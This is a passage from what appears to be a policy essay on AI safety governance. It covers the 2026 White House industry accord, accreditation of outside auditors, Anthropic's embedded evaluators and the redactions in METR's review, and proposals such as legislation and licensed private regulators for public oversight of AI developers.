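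That danger grew on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the pact "morally binding", but it refers only vaguely to possible future laws or regulations. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

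The accord could make the authority more important. Six companies have agreed to use outside evaluators, but the accord is one page long, which leaves little room to define who qualifies. If the authority certified evaluators, it could supply that definition, and Meta and xAI might have to follow criteria that three of their competitors wrote.

### What outside auditors may publish

Certifying auditors would not by itself make them independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests that companies produce themselves or on vendors they select. It proposes an independent clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and provide funding. The planned authority would cover accreditation, but no reported part of the plan would stop a developer from choosing and paying its own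 auditor. That arrangement weakened audits of food companies and of factories in Gujarat.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and others, addresses another weakness, the vagueness of the word "audit". It defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check the company continuously and deeply enough to detect an attempt to deceive them. Customers would learn much more from a certificate that showed the level than from one marked only "audited", and developers would find it harder to advertise a two-week review as permanent supervision.

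Anthropic has moved some way towards continuous checking. In his September essay, Amodei committed the company to giving a team of third-party evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, though Anthropic's commitment is voluntary and a bank can't withdraw a supervisor's access. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that work with embedded evaluators had begun by November.

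METR's review of Anthropic that month, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, shows what such access can achieve. Using internal company data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. It also said publicly that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration, which suggests that METR was not simply trying to please its client.

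But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up too. Readers can see METR's conclusion and its disagreement with the company, but they can't check how METR got from the data to the estimate. Another evaluator who thought the true figure was one and a half or three times the earlier rate couldn't show this from the published report.

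Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of how a company automates its research would be valuable to competitors, and spreading them could make AI progress harder to control. But a company could give the same reason for hiding evidence that was merely embarrassing, and outsiders could not tell the difference. METR did at least disclose that the missing evidence was important, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

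A common standard could improve on this by setting the rules for redaction before an audit starts. For example, it could let auditors publish their conclusions and the range of uncertainty without the company's approval. It could also require a second reviewer, perhaps from CAISI or another public agency, to read the unredacted report and state whether each redaction was justified. If the developers wrote the rules alone, they might keep the final decision on redactions, which would weaken even an excellent auditor.

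### Ways to put the public above the authority

Several proposals would let the industry contribute to standards but give someone else the final say. Brookings argued after the June G7 meeting that governments should accept the industry's offer of standards but make them enforceable. A government could do this by approving each standard, as the SEC does, or by setting its own minimum requirements and letting companies choose how to meet them.

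The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, dates from June, before Hassabis made his proposal. It has a section on CAISI and a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. A statute on these subjects could place a legal duty on developers to let outsiders check their claims, which is what the authority lacks most. It could also state the purpose of the checks, which courts and critics could then use to judge whether later standards had shifted towards the industry's interests.

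OpenAI offered a federal plan in the same week. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), it would turn recent state laws, including California's, into national law, then bar states from making their own. It would also strengthen CAISI. A stronger public agency would be a check on a private authority, but barring state laws would remove another check, because states could no longer respond if the national standard turned out to be weak. If Congress barred state laws but gave CAISI too little money, developers would have only one rule-maker to influence, and it would depend heavily on their help.

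Amodei's November essay also asks for a law. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier overall. This is evidence that at least one founder doesn't see private standards as a substitute for legislation, although a company can sincerely want a law and still prefer one that matches what it already does.

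Government involvement doesn't guarantee openness either. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which a group of advocates sent to President Trump in September, asked the administration to publish the federal framework for reviewing frontier models, which was voluntary and confidential. An AI authority under a secret federal framework would have a supervisor, but researchers and smaller developers still couldn't object to a test they had never seen. FINRA's procedure works better in this respect because the SEC, which can reject proposed rules, also publishes them.

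Another approach would license several private regulators instead of relying on one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the government authorize private bodies to certify developers who choose to take part. In return, developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. The government could revoke the licence of any body that did its job badly. Outside checks of some kind have political support. In October, the nonprofit Fathom (2026) announced a bipartisan council of former governors, security officials and AI experts to promote independent oversight.

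With several regulators, the three founders could not control all the standards through one organisation, and a new regulator could try a better test without waiting for the others to agree. But developers would choose their own regulator, much as meat plants choose their certifier, and a lenient one might attract the most clients. The protection from lawsuits would make a lenient certificate even more valuable. To prevent such leniency, the licensing agency would need to test some of the certified models itself and compare its results with those of the private regulators. It would therefore need access to the models and its own skilled staff.
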